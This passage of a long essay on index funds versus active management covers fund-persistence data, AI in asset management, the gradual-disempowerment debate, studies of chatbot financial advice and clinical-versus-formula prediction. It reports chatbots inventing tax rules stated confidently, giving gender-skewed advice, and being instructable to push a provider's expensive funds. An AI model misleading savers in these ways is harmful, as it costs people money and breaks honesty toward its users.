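The two columns don't cover exactly the same funds. For large companies, the first includes 937 funds and the second 605, so the difference between the columns isn't purely the effect of fees. But most large-company managers would have trailed the index even if they had charged no fees.

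Bonds differ from shares in that most managers of investment-grade and global bonds beat their index before fees, though their charges then used up the advantage. Bond funds' returns lie much closer together than share funds' returns, so a fee of half a percentage point pushes many more bond funds below the index. A low-fee bond manager may therefore be worth hiring. In Morningstar's comparison with real index funds, 45 per cent of active bond funds did better over ten years, the best result for any broad type of investment. But in Swedroe's twenty-year SPIVA figures, about 85 per cent of funds in the median bond category trailed the index.

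Big institutions such as pension funds did better still with bonds. After fees, only 43 per cent of their accounts in the main American bond category trailed the index over ten years, and 34 per cent of "core plus" accounts did. Managers report these results themselves, though, and core-plus managers may buy riskier bonds that the index leaves out, which can raise returns without any skill.

The same problem affects several of the better results for share funds. In 2025, only 41 per cent of small-company funds trailed their index. The scorecard suggests that managers may have gained by also holding some larger companies, which did better that year. In the first half of 2026, only 38 per cent of emerging-market funds and 35 per cent of funds that buy small companies abroad trailed theirs. The index for small foreign companies had the weakest return of any share index in the report, so managers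 who held other shares could beat it more easily.

Active funds' results also vary from year to year. On average across categories, 70 per cent of active bond funds trailed their index in 2025, compared with 38 per cent in the first half of 2026. A saver who switched to active bond funds after reading the 2026 figure would be betting that the conditions behind it would last.

Pedersen cites research in which institutional managers beat their benchmarks by 0.42 percentage points a year after fees, but the SPIVA figures show that 87 per cent of institutions' large-company accounts trailed their benchmark over ten years. The first figure is an average return across many strategies, while the second is a proportion of accounts in one category. Pedersen argues that institutions get better results because finding a good manager takes research, as finding a good share does, and a large pension fund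 can afford a team to do it. An ordinary saver can't, so evidence that a pension fund gains from its managers doesn't show that she would.

### Whether winners keep winning

A saver could ignore the average and choose managers with good records. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues test this by ranking funds against one another each year. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021, 4.5 per cent stayed there in each of the next four years. If the rankings were random, the figure would have been 6.25 per cent, or one in sixteen. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck.

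The numbers are too small to show that winners did worse than chance. Of 334 funds, 15 stayed in the top half throughout. Random rankings would leave about 21, and a gap of that size could easily be luck. The scorecard also reports that none of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there for the next four years, though chance alone would leave fewer than one on average.

Over a shorter period, 49 per cent of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there for both of the next two years, about twice the share expected by chance. Their managers may have been skilled, or the same kinds of shares may have led the market in all three years.

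The scorecard also compares funds' performance over two consecutive five-year periods. By its reasoning, half of the winners in the first period would win again in the second if performance were random, and the results fell well short of this. But it counts funds that closed or changed style in between as not having repeated. Of the large-company funds in the top half from 2016 to 2020, 40 per cent were in the top half again from 2021 to 2025, 35 per cent were in the bottom half, and the remaining quarter had closed or changed style. Slightly more than half of the funds still in the category therefore stayed in the top half.

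Among small-company funds, choosing past winners would have been a bad mistake. Only 15 per cent of the first period's winners won again, and 58 per cent fell into the bottom half. A record of five good years was very little help in choosing a fund, and sometimes misled savers.

### Skilled managers with ordinary returns

Fund managers can be skilled even if their funds don't beat the index. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) describes a model in which managers differ in ability and investors move money to the ones who have done well. In the model, a manager finds it harder to beat the market with more money, so the new money removes the advantage that attracted it.

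Suppose a manager's best ideas would beat the index by 3 per cent a year before fees on a very small sum. Each $100 million he manages lowers that advantage by half a percentage point, because he has to pay more for the shares he wants or turn to his weaker ideas. If he manages $100 million and charges 1 per cent, he beats the index by 2.5 per cent before fees and his clients beat it by 1.5 per cent. Other investors notice and send him money until he manages $400 million. By then his advantage has fallen to 1 per cent, which only covers his fee, so his clients get the same return as the index and nobody has a reason to send him more.

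His fee income has meanwhile risen from $1 million to $4 million a year. If a better manager started with a 5 per cent advantage, her fund would grow to $800 million and she would earn $8 million a year. Clients of both managers would get the index return, because the managers keep the whole reward for their skill. Comparing the funds' returns would therefore not reveal that one manager is much more skilled.

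A working-paper version by Berk and Green (2002) fitted the model to real data on money flows and fund closures, which were consistent with about 80 per cent of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, measured skill in dollars instead of percentage returns. They found that the average fund extracted about $3.2 million a year from the market and that differences between managers lasted for up to ten years.

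Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model incorrectly handles changes in a fund's size that come from investment returns, and offers an alternative. Also, if investors moved their money as the model assumes, clients would break even on average, but in the SPIVA figures they mostly lose. Some people must be leaving money in funds whose performance doesn't justify it, perhaps on the advice of people like the Canadian advisers who sincerely believed in expensive funds.

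Even if an AI adviser is skilled, a saver may not benefit from following it. The adviser may charge as much as its advice would earn her. If the advice is free, other people following it may bid up the price before she buys. Suppose an AI model correctly estimates that a share selling for $100 is worth $105. The first users to buy make money, but once their orders have pushed the price to $105, the next user gains nothing from the same advice.

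### AI in professional investing

Some professional investors seem to have gained from using AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared hedge funds that adopted generative AI after the release of ChatGPT with funds that didn't. The adopters earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more, after adjusting for risk. The researchers attribute the advantage partly to the AI specialists these funds employed, so another fund wouldn't necessarily get the same results by buying the same software.

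This was an advantage over funds that hadn't adopted AI, and it should shrink as more of them do. Sharpe's arithmetic applies to AI traders too. If every active investor used an excellent model, their average return before costs would still be about the market's. SPIVA figures also show no general improvement among mutual funds that invest in large companies. The share trailing the S&P 500 was 60 per cent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and has been higher since.

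Language models trading by themselves have looked better in short tests than in long ones. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested published trading strategies over two decades and more than 100 securities. Most earlier tests had covered short periods and few shares. In the longer tests, the reported advantages shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose, so they missed gains, and too bold when markets fell.

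Tests on past data usually overstate how well a language model picks shares. A model trained on text from 2024 may pick the winners of 2015 because its training data included how shares did that year. Poor test results are therefore more informative than good ones. But much stronger models have appeared since this study, and they might trade better. A fair test has to run forward from the day the model is finished, which is difficult because, as Simonian pointed out, developers keep replacing their models.

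AI could help active investors more by making them cheaper. Take the earlier example, in which indexers own a third of the market, pay 0.05 per cent and lose 0.25 points a year through forced trades. If h is that loss and w is the indexers' share of the market, the average active investor comes out ahead when

active cost < index cost + h/(1 − w).

Here the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.375, or 0.425 per cent. Active investing costs 1 per cent in the example, so AI would have to cut that by more than half, and competition would have to make funds pass the saving on to clients. That could happen without any model predicting share prices better than its rivals. A saver watching for a reason to drop her rule should therefore pay more attention to what AI-run funds charge than to how well their models predict prices.

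### Index funds in an AI economy

If AI systems came to do most of the work, people would have to live on what they own instead of wages. This matters to people who worry about gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them. Optimists reply that people could hold index funds, or have AIs invest for them much as venture capitalists invest other people's money today. On this view, people would keep their share of the growing wealth unless the AIs were egregiously misaligned, meaning their aims were badly at odds with their clients' wishes.

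One objection is that people can miss out even without any misalignment. While OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in them directly, however good their advisers were. Consumer-protection laws reserve many private investments for the wealthy, and other regulations discourage companies from selling shares to the public. An index fund could give savers only indirect exposure, for example through Amazon and Alphabet, which own stakes in Anthropic.

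The optimists answer that such laws restrict AIs at least as much as people, so the laws don't explain how AIs would get ahead of humans. Their critics reply that a few AIs inside the most successful companies would have access, and could copy themselves and reinvest very quickly. But people with the same access and their own AI advisers could presumably reinvest just as fast, so the optimists seem to have the stronger argument. The restrictions do suggest that wealth would become concentrated among the people allowed to invest, at the expense of everyone else.

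Pedersen also points out that nobody can be a passive investor in private companies, because nobody can demand a slice of every private deal on the same terms as the other investors. A successful company usually starts out private, then sells shares to the public, and later joins an index. An index investor owns it only in that last stage. If private AI companies make up 5 per cent of all business wealth and grow tenfold while everything else doubles, total business wealth becomes 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.4 times what it was. A saver who owned only the other companies doubles her money, but her share of the total falls by a sixth.

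Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. If the sale goes ahead, ordinary savers will be able to buy its shares, and index funds will buy them once the indexes they track include the company. Savers could then share in its later growth, but not in the growth they had already missed. They may also pay more than the investors who buy first. Pedersen reports that initial offerings have underpriced new American shares by 10 to 20 per cent on average, and people who buy afterwards pay the higher market price.

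Under the share structure in the filing, index investors could also share in Anthropic's profits and still have almost no control over the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that a trust elects most of the board, and that a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The listing therefore does little to resolve the concerns of people who worry about human influence and not just income.

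Losing her savings would also hurt a person more if she had no wages. This raises her possible loss L in the formula for break-even trust, so an AI adviser would have to be right more often before she should follow its advice to leave a broad fund. A bad pick that costs a worker a few years' savings could leave someone without wages unable to buy food.

Even someone who owned part of every company would see her share of the economy shrink if she lived on the returns while other owners reinvested theirs. Suppose everyone's investments earn 8 per cent a year and she spends half of that, while the others spend nothing. After twenty years, her holding has more than doubled, but it is only 47 per cent of what it would have been if she had reinvested everything. Owners who need to spend only a small part of their returns, whether very rich people or companies run by AI, would come to own a growing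 share of the economy without picking better stocks than she does.

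## What AI advisers tell ordinary savers

AI investment advice usually matches the saver's rule. When people ask in their own words how to invest, the leading chatbots mostly recommend cheap, diversified funds. But they will also pick individual shares for anyone who asks, and they make many mistakes on detailed questions about tax and pensions.

### What investors bought after they got a chatbot

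The best evidence on how people respond to this advice comes from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that gave its users an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) matches investors' questions and the answers they got to their trades and holdings. Baldinger was an unpaid contractor for Mezzi and has no financial interest in it. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), by her supervisor, describes the data as 70,000 pairs of prompts and answers, plus several years of records from all the accounts the investors had linked, including those at other firms.

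Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5 per cent of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18 per cent of its answers. When an investor didn't mention a particular security, about 90 per cent of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds. If the assistant had simply agreed with its users, it would have recommended funds less often.

Investors acted within ten trading days on 36 per cent of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of them would have bought the same thing anyway, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the advice. To estimate that effect, Baldinger used a staggered difference-in-differences design. People started using the assistant at different times, so she could compare the change in adopters' purchases with the change in other investors' purchases over the same months. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a fall in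 the market, cancels out.

After adoption, the share of index funds in new purchases rose by 7.6 percentage points. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the rise appeared in the month of adoption and lasted at least nine months. Gupta puts it at about 23 per cent of the earlier average, so the share went from roughly 33 per cent to 41 per cent. The funds and shares that adopters bought also had lower fees, and 11 to 14 per cent less of the volatility that comes from individual companies rather than the whole market.

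Baldinger measures the change by return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. Suppose a saver's handful of shares has a standard deviation of 20 per cent a year and a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, so she can expect 7 per cent above the riskless return. A diversified portfolio with the same standard deviation and a ratio of 0.40 would offer 8 per cent, so her return loss is 1 percentage point. Adopting the assistant reduced return loss by 0.43 points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for the less diversified portfolios. If a saver would otherwise earn 7 per cent a year, an extra 0.43 points would make her about 13 per cent richer after thirty years. These are gains in expected return, calculated from how investors spread their money, and it will take many years to find out what they actually earn.

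### A change of instructions

In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each user's question, to encourage its assistant to recommend specific tickers (the short codes that identify shares and funds). It reversed the change in January 2026. These changes help to rule out the possibility that people who start using an AI assistant are growing more interested in index funds anyway.

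According to Gupta, the share of answers that explicitly recommended buying a ticker rose from 18 to 33 per cent and then fell to 6 per cent. The share of funds in investors' purchases rose by 8 points when the new instructions took effect and fell by the same amount when Mezzi withdrew them. A gradual change in investors' tastes would not have reversed at the same time.

This is strong evidence that the assistant influenced purchases, but some Americans also trade at the turn of the year for tax reasons, so a similar episode in another season would make the evidence stronger. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because explicit recommendations rose by 15 points and then fell by 27, but purchases moved by the same amount both times.

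In its new instructions, Mezzi asked the models for tickers, but the preference for funds came from the models. A company could just as easily tell its assistant to favour the company's own expensive funds. Researchers have tested whether people notice when a chatbot has been told to promote a worse fund.

Investors followed the advice more often when it referred to their own portfolios. For example, the assistant might use an investor's existing shares to explain why she should buy an index fund. Other personal details made no detectable difference. Gupta thinks this is why the assistant succeeded where finance professors, who gave everyone the same advice, had failed for decades. But an adviser with bad intentions could also refer to a saver's portfolio. Baldinger says in 中金在线's *7万次对话实证研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, that her paper is mainly about how persuasive the models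 are. She warns that a change of model or provider could leave investors worse off.

### Advice over a working life

Mezzi's users already had investments. To find out what a chatbot would tell a broader group, Choukhmane and colleagues at MIT and Stanford asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts each: one describing their finances, one about spending and one about investing. They kept 952 sets of prompts and used them to simulate what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 to 89.

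In one case, a 25-year-old with about $80,000 in savings wanted to enjoy life more without running them down, and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. The researchers changed the figures to match a simulated person aged 26 who earned $68,810 before tax and had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, a separate account for fun, and broad index funds for long-term savings. A second model converted this advice into dollar amounts: $44,378 to spend that year, $5,400 for bonds and cash, and $12,445 for diversified share funds. The simulation then drew the person's next pay rise and investment returns at random, and repeated the process with another respondent's prompts.

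The advice was good on the main points. A third of the respondents owned no shares, while nearly everyone in the simulation came to own them, mostly through diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, but almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30. Many simulated people bought some individual shares, gold or cryptocurrency, but those who held them put only 2 or 3 per cent of their wealth into each type. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

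These are the effects of following the advice completely for a lifetime. Real investors follow it only in part, as the smaller changes among Mezzi's users show.

GPT-5.2 did less well on the details. Choukhmane and colleagues compared its advice with the best plan in a standard economic model, in which people save and invest to get the most from their money over their lifetimes.

| Situation | GPT-5.2's advice | Economic model |
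|---|---|---|
| Choosing how much to save | 31% of saving rates are multiples of 10% | Rates vary smoothly with circumstances |
| Losing a job | Spending falls by about half, as income does | Spending barely falls |
| Share prices change | Existing holdings mostly stay as they are | The investor trades to restore the right mix |
| Spending savings in retirement | More than 98% of withdrawals are 4% of savings or less | Almost everyone withdraws more |

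GPT-5.2's savings advice would suit someone who values next year's well-being about 3 per cent more than this year's, which is an odd preference. The researchers suggest that the model may in effect set high targets because people tend to fall short of them.

GPT-5.2's advice on job loss could do real harm. Suppose a woman takes home $60,000 a year, spends $48,000 and has $100,000 in accessible savings. She loses her job, and benefits and part-time work bring in $30,000. She could keep spending $48,000 for a year by drawing $18,000 from her savings. Advice like this would have her cut her spending to about $24,000 and leave her savings alone, even though they are meant for emergencies. Job loss was also one of the exceptions the saver wrote into her rule at the start, so the advice is weak in one of the few situations where her rule gives no answer.

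Better prompts helped with some of this. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey writes that a typical respondent might ask where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards. When the researchers instead gave GPT-5.2 complete financial details and asked it to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning, it relied less on round numbers and the 4 per cent limit, and gave better advice on spending after a job loss. But it still rarely told people to rebalance their portfolios. Savers who know enough to write such a prompt may also be among those who need the advice least.

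### What the models assume about women

Choukhmane and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into shares when women wrote the prompts. To find out why, they took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommendations for diversified share funds remained when men's and women's prompts had the same label, so that part came from differences in what they wrote. The other third came from the label itself. Labels for race made almost no difference.

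MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery" in their prompts, while men more often used words such as "strategy" and "crypto". Someone who followed the advice given in response to women's prompts would have about 4 per cent less wealth at age 60 than someone who followed the advice given to men, a difference the article puts at roughly $50,000. The gap between people who had asked AI for financial advice before and those who had not was larger, at almost $100,000, mainly because GPT-5.2 advised the inexperienced group to save less.

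*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) says the effect of the gender label could reflect biased training data or reasonable assumptions that women live longer or are more cautious. Longer lives are a weak justification, because a woman who expects to live longer has more years of retirement to pay for and more time to recover from a fall in share prices.

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots treat women differently. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, gave 32 models 64 investor profiles and found no evidence of gender discrimination. The profiles varied in risk preferences and investment experience as well as gender. Researchers may have reached different results because models are less likely to infer a woman's risk tolerance from her gender when her profile states it.

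SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026) describes an audit in which Kriti Mahajan asked the older GPT-4o to advise invented Indian investors and to estimate their wealth, income and savings, without giving it any amounts. When only gender differed, the model assumed that men started with 60 per cent more than women. It projected that its advice would narrow this assumed gap to 47 per cent.

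The advice also depends on the chatbot. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) reports a University of Georgia study that gave seven chatbots three invented cases, changing only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Meta AI recommended fewer shares for women. Claude recommended an emergency fund of $37,500 for everyone, about $10,000 more than the other chatbots' average. All seven recommended withdrawing 4 per cent a year in retirement, so they agreed most closely where a well-known rule of thumb already existed.

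A saver can state her income, savings and willingness to take risk so that the chatbot's advice relies less on guesses. She can also leave out her gender, but most of the gap between the advice men and women receive would remain, because it comes from what they ask about.

### Why some tests find bad advice

Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (*AI Managed Household Portfolios*, 2026) collected recommendations from several models every day and found that the portfolios were undiversified. The models tended to recommend large companies whose shares had recently risen, and selected companies mainly by how much media attention they received. The portfolios showed no statistically significant gain over comparable shares.

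The wording of the prompts largely explains the difference. According to a summary on the research site Altiorem, one set of prompts in *AI managed household portfolios* asked for a portfolio of shares that would beat a market index over a year, which rules out recommending an index fund. The models included ChatGPT 5.2, from the same generation as the GPT-5.2 that recommended diversified funds to the MIT and Stanford respondents. The wording of a saver's question can therefore determine whether she gets her default policy or a bet against it. A chatbot that put her interests ahead of her literal request would first tell her how rarely such bets succeed.

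Chatbots also often get detailed factual questions wrong. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports a test by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn may therefore benefit from doubts about free chatbots. It asked 121 questions about matters such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, five times each. The 17 current models passed 43 per cent of the time overall and 12 per cent on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and required exact figures.

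Under the strict marking, an answer failed if it lacked any required figure, rule, warning or deadline. More than half of the failures were for incomplete answers, which can still cost a saver money if they leave out a deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1 per cent of failures, or about 3.5 per cent of all answers. That is much lower than the headline suggests, but someone who asked thirty such questions could still expect about one answer to contain an invented rule, stated as confidently as the rest.

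Claude Opus 5, which users pay for, passed 61 per cent of the time, while the free Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 18 per cent. Even Opus 5 failed two-thirds of the hard questions. Saturn's scores would be more informative alongside those of human advisers marked the same way.

Wording can also affect how professionals' AI tools assess investments. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) reports that nine OpenAI models changed some of their scores for hypothetical cases when researchers framed the prompts differently. The effects were strongest for scores of large losses or the chance of keeping a client.

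Across these results, AI financial advice is usually sound on how to invest for the long term, where the textbooks agree and the answer is simple. It is much less reliable when the answer depends on an exact rule, or when the user asks for something that even experts seldom manage.

### Half of the recommendations for one fund

On Mezzi, 54 per cent of the recommendations were for a single fund, Vanguard's VTI, which holds nearly the whole American stock market. Gupta compares this with the fund's 16 per cent share of the assets in its category. He calls the pattern "mode collapse", the tendency of models to give everyone the same answer, and suspects that it comes partly from Reddit, where Vanguard has many enthusiasts.

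When chatbots steer many savers to the same investment, the effect depends on what that investment is. A million savers who buy VTI instead of a rival fund that also holds the whole market end up owning almost the same companies, and they affect share prices much as index investors generally do. But if those savers ask for shares that will beat the market and their chatbots all choose the companies in the news, the savers could push up the prices of those few companies and then lose money when prices fall back.

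Concentrating recommendations in one fund, even a good one, has drawbacks. A provider that gets most of the recommendations has less need to keep its fees low, and it votes on behalf of more shareholders. VTI also holds only American companies, so a saver who buys nothing else has no shares in companies elsewhere. Fieberg and colleagues found signs that models' recommendations lean towards investors' home countries, as people's own choices do.

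Chatbots also mention providers that users haven't named. Vanguard products appeared in 7 per cent of the answers that Choukhmane and colleagues collected, although fewer than 3 per cent of respondents had named any specific ticker. Fund companies therefore have a reason to get information about themselves into the training data, and Choukhmane tells 中金在线 that the quality of advice could change if many of them try. If enthusiasts' posts on a public forum helped make one cheap fund the favourite, companies might be able to promote expensive funds by paying for posts.

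Tim de Silva, one of Choukhmane's co-authors, considers the current recommendations reasonable. But he points out in Blumberg's article that AI developers know how many people use their models for financial advice and may have an incentive to sell those users particular products.

### Using the rule to judge the advice

A saver who defers to one of these advisers may therefore end up buying the index fund anyway. If she already buys it every month, any fee for the advice is wasted. The advice instead helps people who had no such rule, like the investors on Mezzi with poorly diversified portfolios, because they can learn the rule from the chatbot.

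But a saver who buys the index fund only because a chatbot recommended it is following the chatbot rather than the rule. If the company changes the chatbot's instructions, she may buy whatever it recommends instead. She is better protected if she learns why the fund is a good choice and writes the rule down herself.

She can then use the rule to judge later advice. If the adviser recommends the index fund, or another that is equally cheap and broad, she can buy it without judging the argument. If it recommends something else, she can ask what the alternative costs, how many companies it holds and how much it would have to gain to be worth the extra risk. For example, she can work out the same day that a fund charging 0.75 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent would cost her an extra $350 a year on savings of $50,000.

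This comparison would reveal a sudden preference for expensive funds, whether it came from new instructions, advertising or altered training data. It works only where she has a default, so she can't use it to check whether a chatbot has invented a tax rule. But she can write defaults for some other decisions in advance. While she still has a job, she could decide that if she loses it, she will use her savings to keep up most of her usual spending for six months. If a chatbot then tells her to halve her spending, she can insist on a good reason before changing her plan.

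## Experts against formulas

Active fund managers trail the index partly because one can beat the market only if another falls behind it. Doctors and parole boards don't compete this way, so all of them could be right at once. Yet when psychologists compared their predictions with those of simple formulas, the formulas usually did at least as well. This research goes back almost a century and is the main evidence outside finance for preferring a rule to an expert.

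### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in a 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In *clinical judgement*, an expert weighs the facts of a case mentally. In *actuarial judgement*, a fixed formula or table turns recorded facts into a prediction. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the conditions for a fair comparison. The question, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, must have a short list of possible answers. The expert and the formula must predict for the same people from the same facts, and somebody must later count how often each was right. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

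The oldest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts, one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. By Recht's figures, 86 per cent of the men who were safe by Burgess's count kept their parole, compared with 85 and 80 per cent of those whom two prison psychiatrists considered safe. Of the men likely to fail by Burgess's count, 51 per cent did, compared with 30 and 51 per cent of those whom the psychiatrists expected to fail. The psychiatrists also declined to make a prediction in many cases, while the count covered everyone.

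The facts that go into a formula can be matters of opinion. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 study of 343 schizophrenic patients about to receive electroshock therapy. The researcher, Wittman, added up 30 ratings of each patient, some as impressionistic as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. She also chose the weights by judgement. Across five possible outcomes, from remission to no improvement, her scale predicted correctly for about 81 per cent of the patients, while the hospital's psychiatrists did so for about 45 per cent. So the advantage of a formula lies in how it combines the facts.

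Experts usually don't catch up with formulas even when they have more facts. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing each student, reading eight pages of background and looking at several extra test scores. An equation that used only the student's high school record and one aptitude test predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

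### How often formulas won

By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, and the formula equalled or beat the experts in all of them. When Meehl reviewed the field again in *Science* in 1989, with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust, there were nearly 100 studies and the result was much the same.

The largest review comparing experts with formulas is by William Grove and colleagues, who published it in full in 2000. They looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour, and found 136, with 617 separate comparisons. They took the median difference in each study and counted it only if it was big enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between being right 50 and 60 per cent of the time. The formula did better by at least that much in 64 studies and the experts did in 8. In the other 64, the difference was too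 small to count.

In most of these studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. Neither training nor experience made a real difference. Grove had hoped to identify areas where experts do better, but the eight studies where they did had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

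In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second synthesis. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, the formula did better in 52 per cent, the two were about equal in 38 per cent, and the experts did better in 10 per cent. According to Palo Alto University, they estimated the formulas' advantage at 13 per cent overall and 17 per cent for violent or criminal behaviour. If an expert is right 60 times in a hundred, a 13 per cent improvement would raise that to about 68.

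Formulas therefore have a real but modest advantage over experts, and ties are common. Grove and Meehl count a tie as a win for the formula because formulas usually cost less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Cost is little reason to prefer a formula to an AI adviser, however, since the AI may cost no more than the clerk.

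### A contest the best formula can't lose

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from Meehl's conditions. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files, and 70 of them will stay out of trouble. Anyone who sees only the files does best by predicting that all 100 will stay out of trouble, and is right 70 times. An expert who knows the rate but tries to pick out the 30 who will reoffend is right only 58 times on average, because nothing in the files distinguishes them. The same reasoning applies to every group of people with matching files. So if the future resembles the past and predictions are judged by their average score, the best method is to look up what usually happened to people with similar files.

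Meehl's contemporary Gordon Allport objected to such reasoning. If 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life will determine whether he does. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette, who may choose a revolver with one bullet in six chambers or one with five. He will play only once, and he will either live or die, but he would be foolish to think the choice doesn't matter.

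Recht's argument applies to the best possible formula, fitted to plenty of data, but it doesn't explain why Burgess could do so well by simply counting how many of 21 factors were favorable.

### Equal weights

Dawes (1979) gave the best-known explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes calls the model "proper" if the weights are chosen to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" otherwise. The simplest improper model converts every fact to a common scale, on which a higher number always points towards the same outcome, and gives them all the same weight.

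Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several kinds of model with human judges. The table shows the correlation between predictions and results, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The last column shows results on new cases for regression, the standard way of fitting weights.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
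| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. Even random weights did, provided each fact counted in the right direction.

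Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts mostly agree. Take two unrelated facts, X and Y. One person scores applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, so they disagree about which fact matters more. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the two people's scores rises to 0.93.

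Regression can find better weights than equal ones, but only with enough data. Dawes says it needs 15 or 20 cases for each fact. The study of students' grades had 90 students and 10 facts, or nine cases per fact, and equal weights did better. The study of psychiatric patients had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 cases per score, and regression did much better. Savers who split their money equally among assets also benefit because fitted weights need so much data. But Grove and Meehl found that weighted formulas did best across all 136 studies, so equal weights are a fallback for people with little data.

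A doctor in a bar once asked Dawes whether he could predict how well the doctor got on with his wife. Dawes proposed subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) recounts that 28 of 30 happy couples made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In a second sample, the correlation between this score and happiness was 0.40. In a third it was 0.81, but those couples rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have influenced their ratings. One woman in that study decided to divorce when she saw her totals.

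According to Dawes, experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

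### A model of the judge

The second column of numbers in Dawes's table comes from a procedure known as bootstrapping. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to diagnose the 861 patients from their personality tests. He then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's answers, without using the patients' true conditions. Of the 29 models, 26 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

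The usual explanation is that formulas are more consistent. Suppose a loan officer's method of judging applicants would be right 80 per cent of the time if she always followed it. On one file in ten she does the opposite of what it recommends, because she is tired or the previous applicant annoyed her. She is then right in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of cases by following her method and in another 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent by departing from it when it was wrong, for a total of 74 per cent. A formula that copied her method would be right 80 per cent of the time without using anything she doesn't know.

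The same reasoning works for correlations. If a judge's scores are a steady policy plus random variation, then

judge's correlation = policy's correlation × √(share of variation due to the policy).

The Illinois judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the outcomes, compared with 0.50 for the models of the judges. If inconsistency explained the whole gap, about 44 per cent of the variation in their judgements, or (0.33/0.50)², would be consistent and the rest would be noise.

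In the table, models of the judges did no better than random weights in three of the four rows, and only trivially better in the other, so bootstrapping doesn't show that the judges had good policies. The judges' contribution was knowing that high grades are a good sign and low grades a bad sign.

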